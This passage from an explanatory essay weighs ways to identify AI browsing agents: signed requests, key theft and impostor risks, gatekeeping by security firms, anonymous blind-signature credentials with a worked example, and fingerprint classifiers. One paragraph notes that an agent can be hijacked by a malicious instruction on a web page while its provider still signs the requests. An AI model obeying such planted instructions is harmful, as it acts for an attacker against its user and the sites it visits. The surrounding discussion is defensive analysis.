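An operator who wants to avoid responsibility has no reason to sign. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself.

Even an honest provider may hesitate to sign its agents' requests. Signing can spare an agent CAPTCHAs, and AWS (2025) announced that its firewall would automatically let verified agents through. But a signature also makes an agent easy to block. Cloudflare could block Manus, for example, because Manus had identified itself. Since 15 September 2026, new Cloudflare sites have by default blocked agents on pages with advertisements, though an agent that Cloudflare doesn't recognise may get through.

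Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon block its Comet assistant. Signing will probably spread only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, since a shop that wants no agents at all gives them a reason to stay anonymous.

### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A signature is much harder to forge than a fingerprint. Any site a browser visits can copy the browser's fingerprint, but checking a signature doesn't reveal the private key needed to make one.

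If someone did steal a provider's key, their agents could pass as the provider's on every site that trusted the key. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. The provider can remove the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the provider's keys expire, which takes a day in one of the draft's examples. Short expiry times limit how long a copied signature can be reused, but a thief with the key can make new signatures.

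An impostor may not need to steal a key if the site checks keys carelessly. The impostor could publish a key on their own website and visit the airline once, so that the airline stores it. On the next visit, the impostor signs with the same key but gives ChatGPT's address. If the airline looks up keys by their codes alone, it will find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the visit to ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the airline would never contact OpenAI's website. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

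A signature doesn't protect against hijacked agents. If an agent follows a malicious instruction on a web page, its provider still signs the requests, and tracing a pseudonym would identify the agent's owner rather than whoever wrote the instruction. The provider's log of what the agent read would be better evidence of who caused the harm.

### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can publish a key, and any site can check a signature without help from a security company. But the site still has to decide which signers to trust, and many sites leave that to companies such as Cloudflare. When a customer turns on signing, AWS registers the browser's keys with Cloudflare, HUMAN and Akamai. A new agent from an unknown developer could have a valid signature and still be blocked because it isn't on those companies' lists.

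Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the protocol "the right primitive", but argues that its current form mainly suits Cloudflare and its customers. Nottingham's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) records a wider concern that sites might start requiring every bot to authenticate. It would then be harder to launch a new bot, and the large ones would face less competition. Some people also object that finer control over bots gives sites too much power over how people read the web, such as with accessibility tools or their own agents.

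Nottingham also gives arguments in favor of signatures. Sites already block bots by IP address, which is hard on small developers who rent servers. They may share an address with someone else's badly behaved bot, and they lose their reputation when they change addresses, whereas a signature moves with them. Nottingham also points out that some bots have more power than the sites they visit.

These arguments are about different ways of using the same signature. Small developers gain if sites let unfamiliar signers in and judge them by what they do, but if sites admit only signers on an approved list, the companies that keep the lists gain.

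### Will people have to identify themselves too?

If most well-behaved agents sign their requests, a site may start to suspect every visitor that doesn't, including humans. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, but their protocol can't stop a site from drawing conclusions from one.

Collins (2026) reports in *Keeping the internet authentic* that Cloudflare is working with browser makers on a protocol to verify both human visitors and AI agents. This is apparently the protocol that Montti (2026) calls PACT in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*.

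Anonymous credentials let a site check visitors without learning their names. Each credential proves one fact about its holder, for example that they are a real customer who hasn't used up today's allowance of seat holds. One way to make them is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. The issuer has a public key, the numbers n and e, and a private key, d. Each step of the calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by n.

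1. The customer's software picks a random number m, which will be the token, and another random number r to disguise it.
2. It sends the issuer m × rᵉ.
3. The issuer checks that the customer is entitled to a token, then raises the number it received to the power d. Because d reverses the effect of e, the result is mᵈ × r.
4. The software divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on m.

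If n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with 4 as the token and 2 as the disguise, the issuer receives 4 × 2³, or 32. Raising 32 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 32, so the issuer sends back 32. The software divides this by the disguise to get 16. The airline can check the signature by calculating 16³, or 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, the same as the token.

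The issuer saw only the number 32, which could have come from a different token with a different disguise. It therefore can't tell later which customer had token 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

If each customer received three tokens a day and the airline required one for each hold, nobody could hold more than three seats a day without getting tokens from someone else. The airline would only need to keep a list of used tokens. But it couldn't tell whether two holds came from the same customer, and if a court subpoenaed the issuer to find out who had made them, the issuer could only provide a list of everyone who had received tokens.

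That may be a good trade-off for seat holds, because each hold does little damage and a daily limit prevents most of it. It would be a poor one for a break-in, where one visit can do a lot of harm and the victim needs to find the person responsible. Some credentials let a trusted party reveal the holder in such cases. This power can be split between two bodies, as in the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe. The customer would then have to trust those bodies not to misuse that power.

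Browserbase already lets customers prove that a verified human is behind an agent without revealing who that person is or going through the usual identity checks. Customers give this proof to Browserbase, not to the sites the agent visits. If such an agent held the airline's seats, Browserbase might have little more to hand over than a digital wallet address.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it identifies | Cooperation needed | How someone could fake it | Privacy cost |
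|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | a browser, or the machines of a cloud provider | none | copy another browser's traits | high, since the site examines every visitor |
| Provider's signature | the provider | provider | steal the private key | low |
| Signature with a pseudonym | one customer account | provider, and usually a court for the name | steal the key or use someone else's account | moderate, since the site can link visits |
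| Anonymous credential | a fact about the operator | issuer and operator | obtain someone else's token | very low |
| Provider's logs | the account behind a session, and often what it did | provider, and usually a court | use someone else's account or alter the logs | high if the provider keeps them for long |

A signature with a pseudonym comes closest to what the airline wants, but no provider mentioned here offers one yet. The provider's logs already exist and can show both what an agent did and whose account it used.

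### Are fingerprints still needed for unsigned agents?

The main argument for keeping fingerprints is that the people a site most needs to trace are the least likely to sign their agents' requests. Unsigned agents will also be common for some time. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and even Google doesn't yet sign all its agent's requests.

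The argument holds for detection, since a classifier such as FP-Agent doesn't need the provider's help. But detecting an unsigned agent doesn't identify its operator. Fingerprints help with that mainly when the agent is self-hosted and its operator hasn't disguised it.

Signing may also make detection less reliable for the agents that don't sign. In the earlier example, with 100 agents among the airline's 10,000 daily visitors, the classifier wrongly flagged 297 people, about 75% of the visitors it flagged. If 80 of the agents sign, the classifier only has to find the other 20, but it still flags the same 297 people. Even if it catches all 20 agents, about 94% of the visitors it flags are people. A fingerprint therefore becomes a weaker reason to block an unsigned visitor as more agents sign.

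Fingerprints could help check signatures. If a request has OpenAI's signature but comes from a browser unlike any that OpenAI runs, someone may have stolen a key or copied a signature. OpenAI may also just have updated its machines, so the airline would do better to ask OpenAI than to block the visitor.

The airline could avoid much of the problem by leaving its fares open to everyone and asking for a login, a deposit, a signed pseudonym or an anonymous token only when a visitor wants to hold a seat. It would then matter much less whether an unsigned visitor was an agent. Agents may soon be able to pay such a deposit themselves, since Cloudflare announced wallets and optional identities for them in August 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

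A news site has a harder choice, because an agent gets the content as soon as it loads the page. Unless the site makes every reader log in or pay, it will still need fingerprints or behaviour to detect agents that don't sign their requests.
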